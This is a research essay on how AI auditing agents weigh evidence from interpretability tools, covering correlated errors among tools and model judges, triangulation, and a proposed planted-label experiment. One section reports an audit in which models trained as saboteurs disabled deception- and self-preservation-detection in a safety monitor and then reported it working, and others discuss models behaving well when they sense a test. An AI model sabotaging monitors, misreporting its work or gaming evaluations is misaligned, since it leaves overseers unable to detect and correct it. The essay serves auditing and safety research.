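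The final report alleges "systematic fabrication across virtually all areas of human knowledge" and lists 139 behaviours. The game's designers had invented 52 biases, so at least 87 of the entries are duplicates, by-products or something else. Some are common chatbot habits, such as closing with a question. One entry describes the target as avoiding telling users to see a doctor, while another describes it as recommending professional consultation in every field.

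The summary puts the agent's confidence in this root cause at 95%. At turn 133 the agent had given the same figure for the narrower one. If $A$ is training on fictional studies of grader biases and $B$ is the additional fabrication in history, beekeeping and the rest, then

$$P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

so the broader claim needed a good deal of evidence for $B$ to come close to the same confidence. The agent offered as proof that a system prompt could suppress all the behaviours, which supposedly showed that the target had learned them from fabricated content. But a system prompt forbidding film recommendations would probably also work on a model that had learned to recommend films from a biased grader.

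This outcome came mainly from tests that couldn't distinguish between the alternatives and a generous reading of their results. A lack of exploration doesn't explain it, because the agent continued for about 640 turns after its first report. Nor does anchoring on the first idea, because the agent had already given up its original hypothesis. The instruction to keep going may also have contributed, because an agent that has already found the answer and must produce more can only add to it. A grader who checks only whether a report mentions the invented studies would accept both the first and last reports.

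This is a single transcript that Anthropic chose to release, so it can't show how common the pattern is, but it does show that more exploration doesn't always fix the problem.

### Making predictions before looking

One remedy is to make the agent predict new results from its explanation and investigate further if the predictions fail. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas et al., 2025) applies this to models that recognise objects in pictures. Its agent, SAIA, runs on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and has to discover what a model relies on besides the object itself. For example, a vase detector might respond to flowers.

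This is close to a rule-discovery task, because Li and colleagues built 130 models with known rules. Each combines an ordinary object detector with a check for one attribute, such as colour, background or a person's age. If the attribute is missing, the model lowers its score. SAIA can generate and edit images and see how the model scores them.

When SAIA reaches a conclusion, a separate copy of the language model writes prompts for two new sets of images, one that should score high if the conclusion is right and one that should score low. An image generator produces the pictures, and the model under study scores them. If the two sets' average scores are too close, SAIA gets the results and begins another round, up to a limit of ten. In one case, SAIA had concluded that a model recognised teddy bears by their educational settings. The new images scored highest when they showed a child playing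 with the bear, so the agent narrowed its explanation.

Over these rounds, the explanations got steadily better at predicting whether a new image would get a high or low score. SAIA also beat a version that ran ten independent agents without this step and kept the explanation that predicted best. This is more informative than Anthropic's comparison of 13% with 42%, because here the baseline also had ten attempts. SAIA usually stopped after two to four rounds, so the benefit seems to come from showing the agent its failed predictions, and not just from more attempts.

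The size of the benefit is harder to judge, because SAIA keeps working until it passes a test very similar to the one Li and colleagues use to score it, which gives it an advantage over the other methods. They also had GPT-4 compare explanations with the rule they had built in. When the model relied strongly on the attribute, GPT-4 preferred SAIA's explanation about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. So the explanations improved, but by less than one might conclude from the prediction scores alone.

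#### A correct prediction can hide a second cause

Li and colleagues also built ten models with two attributes each. Five responded only when both attributes were present, as in a detector for wooden benches on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in four of these five models, while the agent without self-reflection found both in none. The other five models responded to either attribute, and SAIA found both in only one of them.

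The reason is probably that the agent stops once it has found one of them. Suppose a detector responds to benches that are wooden or on a beach, and SAIA has discovered only that it responds to wooden ones. SAIA predicts high scores for wooden benches and low scores for the rest. Unless one of the non-wooden benches it tests is on a beach, the predictions come true and the investigation ends. Passing the test therefore shows only that the explanation works on the cases the agent thought of. This is a serious gap for an auditor, because a model can give the same bad advice for two unrelated reasons.

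SAIA also did worse on rules that run against common associations, such as an apron detector that prefers aprons worn by men. Li and colleagues think the agent may look for evidence that fits its language model's expectations. But the image generator SAIA relies on may also draw unusual combinations badly, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Further rounds still improved the results on models with such rules.

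#### Rivals that predict something different

Another common proposal is to make the agent consider several hypotheses at once. AuditBench's instructions already require this, but the agents that read Petri's summaries still spent much of their effort on the ideas in them. The agent in Anthropic's transcript also wrote down alternative hypotheses. Every AuditBench setting includes these instructions, so the results don't show how much they helped. But listing alternatives evidently isn't enough if the agent then asks questions that would have the same answer under every hypothesis.

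The list becomes useful when the agent writes a prediction next to each rival before choosing a query. In the savings example, with invented figures, these might be the chances that the chatbot advises against a change:

| Question about | If it distrusts banks | If it discourages all switching |
|---|---|---|
| A better savings account | 90% | 90% |
| A cheaper phone contract | 10% | 90% |

Advice to keep the old phone contract multiplies the odds of the second hypothesis over the first by nine, while advice to stay with the old savings account doesn't change them. An agent that filled in this table would have no reason to ask about savings accounts again, however interesting the label looked.

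Written predictions also make it harder to explain away a result. If the agent in the transcript had predicted unusual naming in the Python function, the reply would have counted as a failure, whatever else it contained. It would be safer to have a separate model compare the prediction with the result without seeing the agent's theory, since the agent's summary at turn 202 was so inaccurate. This adds one short model call per test.

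However, Kraishan's instruction to check each result against expectations didn't help Claude Haiku 4.5 catch silent errors. Requiring the agent to write down its expectation before the call is stricter, because the agent can't adjust it afterwards, but the agent may still follow this instruction only superficially. A prediction is also useless if it would come true under every hypothesis, as when an agent steers with a "distrust of banks" feature and predicts that the model will talk about banks.

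## When checking one tool against another corrects errors and when it amplifies them

An agent that doubts a result can test it with another tool. If the two tools fail on different cases, the second removes many of the first one's errors. If they fail on the same cases, most of the errors remain and the agent becomes more confident in them.

### Two tests on the same leads

In the earlier example, an agent scanned 1,000 labelled features and flagged, on average, 1.6 relevant ones and about 20 irrelevant ones, so about 7% of the flagged features were relevant. Suppose the agent now runs a second test on every flagged feature, and this test passes 75% of the relevant ones. How much this helps depends on how many irrelevant ones also pass. The table compares two cases, again with invented figures.

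| | Second test errs independently | Second test shares the scan's error |
|---|---|---|
| Good leads that pass | 1.2 of 1.6 (75%) | 1.2 of 1.6 (75%) |
| False leads that pass | 2 of 20 (10%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.75 / 0.10 = 7.5 | 0.75 / 0.60 = 1.25 |
| Share of surviving leads that are good | 37.5% | about 9% |

The likelihood ratio is the factor by which a pass multiplies the odds that a lead is good:

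$$\frac{1.6}{19.96} \times 7.5 \approx 0.60, \qquad \frac{1.6}{19.96} \times 1.25 \approx 0.10$$

If the tests share an error but the agent assumes they are independent, it will believe that 37.5% of the surviving leads are good when only about 9% are. The second test makes the agent five times as confident in the leads while barely raising the share that are good.

Testing the second tool on its own wouldn't reveal the problem. Suppose it passes 60% of the 20 irrelevant features that the scan flagged and 10% of the other 978. Its overall rate of false passes is then 11%. A developer could correctly report that figure, but the agent would be using the tool on the flagged features, where it passes 60% of the irrelevant ones.

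To get the right figure, a developer has to run both tools on features whose function is already known and count how many of the first tool's false leads pass the second. Twenty false leads should be enough, since about 2 should pass in the independent case and about 12 in the other.

A shared error also makes a rejection less informative. A lead that fails the second test has a 2% chance of being good if the tests err independently, but about a 5% chance if they share an error, which is not much below the original 7%.

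Dependence can also help. If the second tool is especially good at catching the kind of false lead the scan produces, and passes only 2% of them, three quarters of the leads it passes are good. So it may be better to choose a second tool that is strong where the first is weak than one with higher average accuracy.

### Why interpretability tools err together

In the savings-account example, the agent read a feature's label and then steered with the same feature, so both steps relied on one SAE. If that SAE has a single feature for both small print and bank warnings, the label describes the mixture badly and steering adds the mixture to the target's activations. If the SAE has no feature for discouraging people from switching, the agent can't find that concept in a label or add it in a steering test. We can infer these errors from how the tools work, but not how often they occur. Steering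 with a direction made from contrasting prompts would avoid this dependence on the SAE.

Tools may also share a language model. A model that summarizes some passages as "distrust of banks" is probably more likely to explain the target's advice that way too. In AuditBench, Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered the SAE's labels for a shared theme and then read the surviving labels as the investigator. If Haiku identifies a false theme while filtering, it can repeat the mistake as the investigator.

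Tools can also share an error because they use the same prompts. AuditBench's SAE, logit lens and activation oracle all use the same 50, and none of them helped with the target that gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. An agent with all three might have taken three null results as three separate pieces of evidence that nothing was wrong, although the prompts may never have triggered the behaviour.

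Scaffolded user sampling, a tool that generated new inputs, did much better on this behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested it on two versions of the target with the weaker concealment training, and report that agents using it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one and 14 of 16 on the other. When the target had to write the user's messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the target treated people from different AI companies.

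Finally, the agent may use the first result to word its second query, for example by turning a label into a leading question for an activation oracle. CHIVE, which tests explanations by editing prompts, has two safeguards against this influence. It fixes the question that defines the behaviour before running any experiments, and the model that describes each edit doesn't know the edit's outcome. An investigator agent could similarly ask a copy of itself that hasn't seen the label to write the second query.

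### How much a second model's agreement is worth

A second opinion from another company's model can still repeat the first model's error, because language models make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even after accounting for the company.

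Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models overrated those less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. An agent checking a feature label could accept a false label for the same reason.

A standard formula converts the average correlation $\bar{\rho}$ between the errors of $n$ judges into an equivalent number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{\rho}}$$

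Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how many independent judges a panel is worth when its members choose the better of two replies. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompt styles each. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, so the ten were worth about 3.5 independent judges. On the main dataset, judges with different prompt styles shared errors just as much as judges with the same style, which is a reason to doubt that rewording a question gives an agent a second opinion.

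More accurate judges shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

Pairs of one frontier model and one small open model had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five open judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 and the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three frontier judges alone still did better, at 93.3%. A model that makes different mistakes can still be a poor judge, so an agent needs to consider both accuracy and independence when it chooses a second model.

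Even a unanimous vote can be wrong. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of the items they agreed on. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, though they didn't always give the same wrong answer.

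Some of these items were ambiguous, since Kohli deliberately included ones on which human annotators had disagreed. But dividing the items by difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Methods that weighted some judges more than others closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a similar result on a subject with more definite answers. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%.

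None of these models were judging feature labels, so the exact figures may not apply to interpretability. Given these figures, though, it is unsafe to count agreement between two companies' models as two independent pieces of evidence.

### The philosophical argument over varied evidence

Philosophers of science have long discussed why a result is more convincing when people reach it in several ways. Wimsatt (1981) calls this triangulation in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, which opens with Charles Peirce's comparison between a chain, which is no stronger than its weakest link, and a cable, which can be strong even if every fibre is thin. An agent's results form a chain when it uses each one to choose its next query, and are meant to form a cable when it runs several tools separately on the same question.

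Wimsatt uses the term "pseudo-robustness" for agreement between methods that only seem to be independent. The report on the savings chatbot is an example, because its three pieces of evidence all depend on one label.

The usual argument for triangulation is that two different processes are very unlikely to produce the same false result (Hudson, *Seeing Things*, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). Hudson objects to the notion of independence behind this argument. Menon's *Robustness and Independent Evidence* distinguishes two kinds of independence. Methods may rest on different materials or assumptions, or their results may be statistically independent, and the first doesn't guarantee the second. An SAE and an NLA are built very differently, but both may go wrong when the activation lacks the information the agent is looking for.

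#### Asking one instrument twice

Varied evidence can be weaker than repeated evidence. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, analyse an instrument that is fully reliable with probability $r$ and otherwise useless. A useless instrument returns "yes" with probability $a$, regardless of the truth and independently on each use.

In their full model, the instrument tests a consequence of the hypothesis. To keep the sums short, suppose it tests the hypothesis directly. Two "yes" reports then multiply the odds of the hypothesis by

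$$L_{\text{one}} = 1 + \frac{r}{(1-r)\,a^2}, \qquad L_{\text{two}} = \left(1 + \frac{r}{(1-r)\,a}\right)^2$$

depending on whether they come from one instrument or from two independent ones.

When $r = 0.2$ and $a = 0.1$, two "yes" reports from one instrument multiply the odds of the hypothesis by 26, but one "yes" from each of two instruments multiplies them by only 12.25. If the hypothesis is true, a single instrument says "yes" twice whenever it is reliable, while two instruments both say "yes" only if each is reliable or guesses correctly. Hartmann and Bovens (2001) had already noted that one instrument can confirm a hypothesis more than several independent ones.

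In this simplified version, the result holds only when $(1-a)(1-r)$ is above one half. With $a = 0.1$, the probability that the instrument is reliable must be below about 44%.

The result also depends on how a useless instrument behaves. Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, replaces the guessing instrument with a biased one, which always gives the same answer. A second report from a biased instrument adds nothing, so varied evidence is stronger again. With the same values of $r$ and $a$, the figures are:

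| Evidence for the hypothesis | Factor by which it multiplies the odds |
|---|---|
| One "yes" | 3.5 |
| Two from one instrument that guesses afresh if useless | 26 |
| Two from one instrument that is biased if useless | 3.5 |
| Two from independent instruments | 12.25 |

A feature label behaves like a biased instrument because it never changes, so rereading it repeats any error. An activation oracle may behave like a biased instrument or a noisy one, and the agent can't tell which from agreement between the oracle's sampled answers.

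#### Asking about different things

An agent can also vary its evidence by testing different consequences of its hypothesis. Claveau and Grenier show in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that this doesn't always give stronger support, even when the instruments are biased.

Suppose one model judges all the target's replies. It has a 20% chance of being reliable; otherwise, it is equally likely to always say "yes" or always say "no". Each consequence of the hypothesis has a 50% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 10% chance if it is false. By Claveau and Grenier's formulas, two "yes" reports about one consequence multiply the odds of the hypothesis by 1.19, while "yes" reports about two different consequences multiply them by 1.12. Even if the hypothesis is true, both consequences are less likely to hold than a single one, so "yes" reports about both are more likely to come from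 a biased judge.

The difference is small, but testing different consequences would help a great deal if the judge were reliable. An agent should check the judge before adding more questions. Claveau and Grenier conclude that the general preference for varied evidence is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

These calculations can't give realistic probabilities for interpretability tools. As *Varieties of Error and Varieties of Evidence in Scientific Inference* (2023) points out, both kinds of model treat an unreliable instrument as completely uninformative. But the label "distrust of banks" was partly right, since the feature did respond to warnings about banks.

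Schupbach finds accounts based on independence unsatisfactory and proposes one based on explanation. Harris (2025), in *Robustness Reexamined*, discusses the limits of that proposal when the methods are all models. Still, thinking about explanations gives an investigator a useful question before choosing a check: what else could have produced the first result? If the labelling model may have seen only passages about banks, the agent should read more passages, because steering with the feature wouldn't address that possibility.

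### Three kinds of check

An agent can check a result by reading the same activations with another tool, changing the activations, or trying new prompts. Each check has different things in common with the original result.

| Check | What it may share with the first result | Error it can expose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the same activations again | the prompts, the activations and often the labels | a mistake that only one of the tools makes | whether a feature affects the reply |
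| Changing the activations | the prompts, and a direction chosen by its label | a feature with no effect on the reply | whether the label is right, and whether side effects caused the change |
| Trying new prompts | the hypothesis, and the model that judges the replies | a wrong prediction about behaviour | causes that predict the same replies, and triggers that nobody tried |

A second reading is easy to get, but it can lead an agent to discard a better guess. In an example from Karvonen and colleagues, Gemma-3-27B had to write an introduction for a headline saying that a *Gilligan's Island* star "gave the crew more than expected". It invented a story about the actor's secret charity work. A predictor agent had to judge whether changing "crew" to "fans" would affect the story.

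The predictor first gave the change a probability of 0.34. It lowered this to 0.20 after reading an NLA's description of the activation at "crew", which mentioned a 1960s television show but not charity. The edit did remove the charity story. Running the edited prompt could correct the mistake because it produced new evidence from the target.

Changing the activations also produces new evidence, though a feature chosen by its label carries any error in the label into the experiment.

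#### Returning to the target thirty times

CHIVE's comparison of 30 replies before and after each edit is an example of the third kind of check. A yes-or-no question about a single reply defines the behaviour, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers it for every reply. The result is the change in the share of "yes" answers.

Thirty replies are enough to detect large effects. If the true rate is $p$ both before and after an edit, the measured difference has a standard error of

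$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{30}}$$

This is at most 13 percentage points, so chance would almost never produce the 50-point change that CHIVE requires to count a claim as true. CHIVE can count a claim as false even when the rate changes by up to 15 points, so a claim counted as false may still involve a real but modest effect.

New samples don't protect against a badly designed edit, which may change two things at once or work only with one particular wording. For their evaluation, Karvonen and colleagues had an agent recreate each edit from its description and run it again, and about 90% of the results replicated. Another filter removed about 10% of claims because the edit changed more than one factor. These rates are manageable, but an agent that runs one edit and trusts the result will sometimes be wrong.

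Such checks aren't very expensive. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of an evaluation-quality investigation, with roughly 10 to 15 experiments, at about $1.90 in API fees, excluding the cost of running the target. Using fewer experiments and only ten replies per prompt cut this to about $0.90.

#### Behaviour that never appears

CHIVE leaves out behaviours that occur in fewer than 30% of replies, because rare ones are harder to measure. An auditor may care about those most. If the target does something harmful in 1% of replies to a prompt, the chance of seeing it at least once in 30 replies is

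$$1 - 0.99^{30} \approx 0.26$$

So the agent will miss it about three times out of four. Even a behaviour that occurs in nearly 10% of replies has about a 5% chance of not appearing in a sample of 30.

Sampling more replies helps an agent find rare behaviour, but not behaviour that needs a trigger. An agent could ask the AuditBench target for feedback a thousand times without learning how it treats Anthropic researchers, if no prompt identifies the user as one. The agent would learn more from those replies by varying the user's job, employer and purpose. A target that recognises tests and behaves well during them would be even harder to catch, because all the agent's prompts might share the features that the target uses to recognise a test.

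Behavioural checks also can't distinguish between two internal causes that lead to the same replies. For example, a model might refuse a harmful request because it objects to the request or because it suspects a test, and its reply could be identical in both cases. The agent could try to remove signs of a test from the prompt, but it may not know which signs the model has noticed.

### Anthropic's saboteur audit

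In January 2026, Treutlein and colleagues tested a lighter version of Anthropic's pre-deployment audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two were benign, and three were trained to sabotage Anthropic's work but not trained to hide it. When asked to fix a safety monitor that kept crashing, one saboteur made the functions that detect deception and self-preservation return empty lists, then reported that the monitor was working.

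In the automated part of the audit, Petri produced about 2,100 conversations from about 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to judge the models. He estimated the chance of trying to sabotage Anthropic at more than 97% for each saboteur and less than 50% for each benign model.

The auditing agent's overall report and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had found clear evidence against the other two, and its summaries of individual conversations nearly always flagged the sabotage. But the overall report left this evidence out, and the two models' average scores didn't stand out, possibly because all five models misbehaved more than the ordinary Claude Sonnet 4.5.

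Bowman found the missing evidence by reading the highest-scoring conversations, without making any new observations of the targets. This human check worked because it went back to the original conversations, whereas a second opinion based only on the final report would have missed the same two saboteurs.

One of the benign models, while acting as a monitor, gave a clearly false and misleading report that could have caused a false alarm. Bowman looked for more clear examples of sabotage by that model, found none, and kept his estimate below 50%. An agent could likewise look for a second, separate example before accusing a model.

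Sampling differently might have given more evidence. After the game, the researchers described a prompt outside the usual assistant role that made one saboteur say it planned to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors. The auditor hadn't found this during the game.

The result is encouraging for open sabotage, but two benign models are too few to estimate the rate of false accusations. An auditor that wrongly accused half of all benign models would still have a one in four chance of clearing both. The saboteurs also left plain evidence in their actions, and some had learned from documents or examples that may have made them easier to expose. Treutlein and colleagues expect models whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes to be much harder to catch. The audit relied on conversations and behaviour, so it doesn't show whether reading activations would have helped.

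### What tool readings add in system cards

Anthropic also uses interpretability tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. In the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), it used them to examine questions such as whether a model suspected, without saying so, that it was being tested. Karvonen and colleagues discuss how much these readings can add to the evidence in a transcript.

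One claim from recent cards is that a model knew its clean-up code was concealing misbehaviour. The transcript can show what the code removed, and perhaps how the model described it. A reading of the activations might add evidence that the model was representing concealment at the time. If both point to concealment, the claim becomes more plausible, but the reading may reflect the same visible code that made the auditor suspect concealment.

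The timing of these readings also matters, because researchers often take them after the model has acted. A model that has just deleted evidence may represent its action as deceptive even if it had no intention to deceive beforehand. A reading from before the action would be better evidence of intent, though researchers would still need to test whether the intent affected what the model did.

Evaluation awareness raises a similar problem. Auditors usually suspect it before they use any tool, so a matching description supports an idea they already had. A match can still be useful, but if auditors look through many descriptions and report only the most striking matches, readers also need to know how often similar descriptions appear in ordinary conversations.

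When a tool disagrees with a transcript, the auditor can't assume the tool is right just because it reads the activations. Suppose a model's written reasoning treats a task as real, while an NLA says the model sees the task as a test. The model may suspect a test without writing it down, or the NLA may have invented the suspicion. If editing the prompt to make the task look more or less like a test changes the model's behaviour, that could help the auditor tell which is true.

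Because most of the case studies lack a comparison with the transcript alone, Karvonen and colleagues suggest that future investigations separate what the transcript already shows from what only the tools reveal. For example, one investigator could write down a conclusion from the transcript before seeing any tool output, then record what changes. This would also make it easier to see conflicts between tools, which a final summary tends to obscure.

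### An experiment with a planted label

No published experiment appears to show how often an error in one interpretability tool survives checks by other tools. Researchers could measure this by planting a false feature label and following it through an investigation.

They would need target models whose behaviour they already know, including some with no hidden behaviour. In each target, they would pick a feature that is active in the conversations under investigation and give the agent either its correct label or a false one. Everything else would stay the same. The agent would then have access to one of several checks:

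- an attribution graph that displays the same label
- an NLA or activation oracle that never receives the label
- steering with the labelled feature
- removing that feature from the original conversations
- new prompts written by the agent
- new prompts written by another agent that hasn't seen the label

The main result would be how often the final report contains the false claim when the label is wrong, minus how often it does when the label is correct. The subtraction accounts for agents that may suspect a bias against banks without a label suggesting it. Researchers should also record the agent's confidence in the claim after each step. A check that leaves the false claim in place and raises that confidence has amplified the error, even if the agent would have reported the claim anyway.

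If researchers invent the false labels, they may look odd enough for an agent to notice. It would be more realistic to collect labels that a language model wrote and that later failed on a wider sample of texts, because these would preserve the kind of mistake that the labelling model and the investigator may share.

About 95 independent runs per condition would usually be enough to tell a 60% rate of false reports from a 40% one. Running the agent many times on a few labels wouldn't provide that many independent results. If runs with the same label have a correlation of 0.3, the formula for judges gives

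$$\frac{16}{1 + 15 \times 0.3} \approx 2.9$$

so 16 runs on one label would be worth only about three. It would be better to use around a hundred different labels, with one run of each in every condition.

If shared errors are the main problem, false claims should survive most often when the later tool reuses the label or its feature, and least often when another agent writes the new prompts. If false claims survive about equally often under every check, including good checks that produced clear evidence against the label, the problem is more likely to be how the agent weighs evidence, and adding another tool probably won't fix it.
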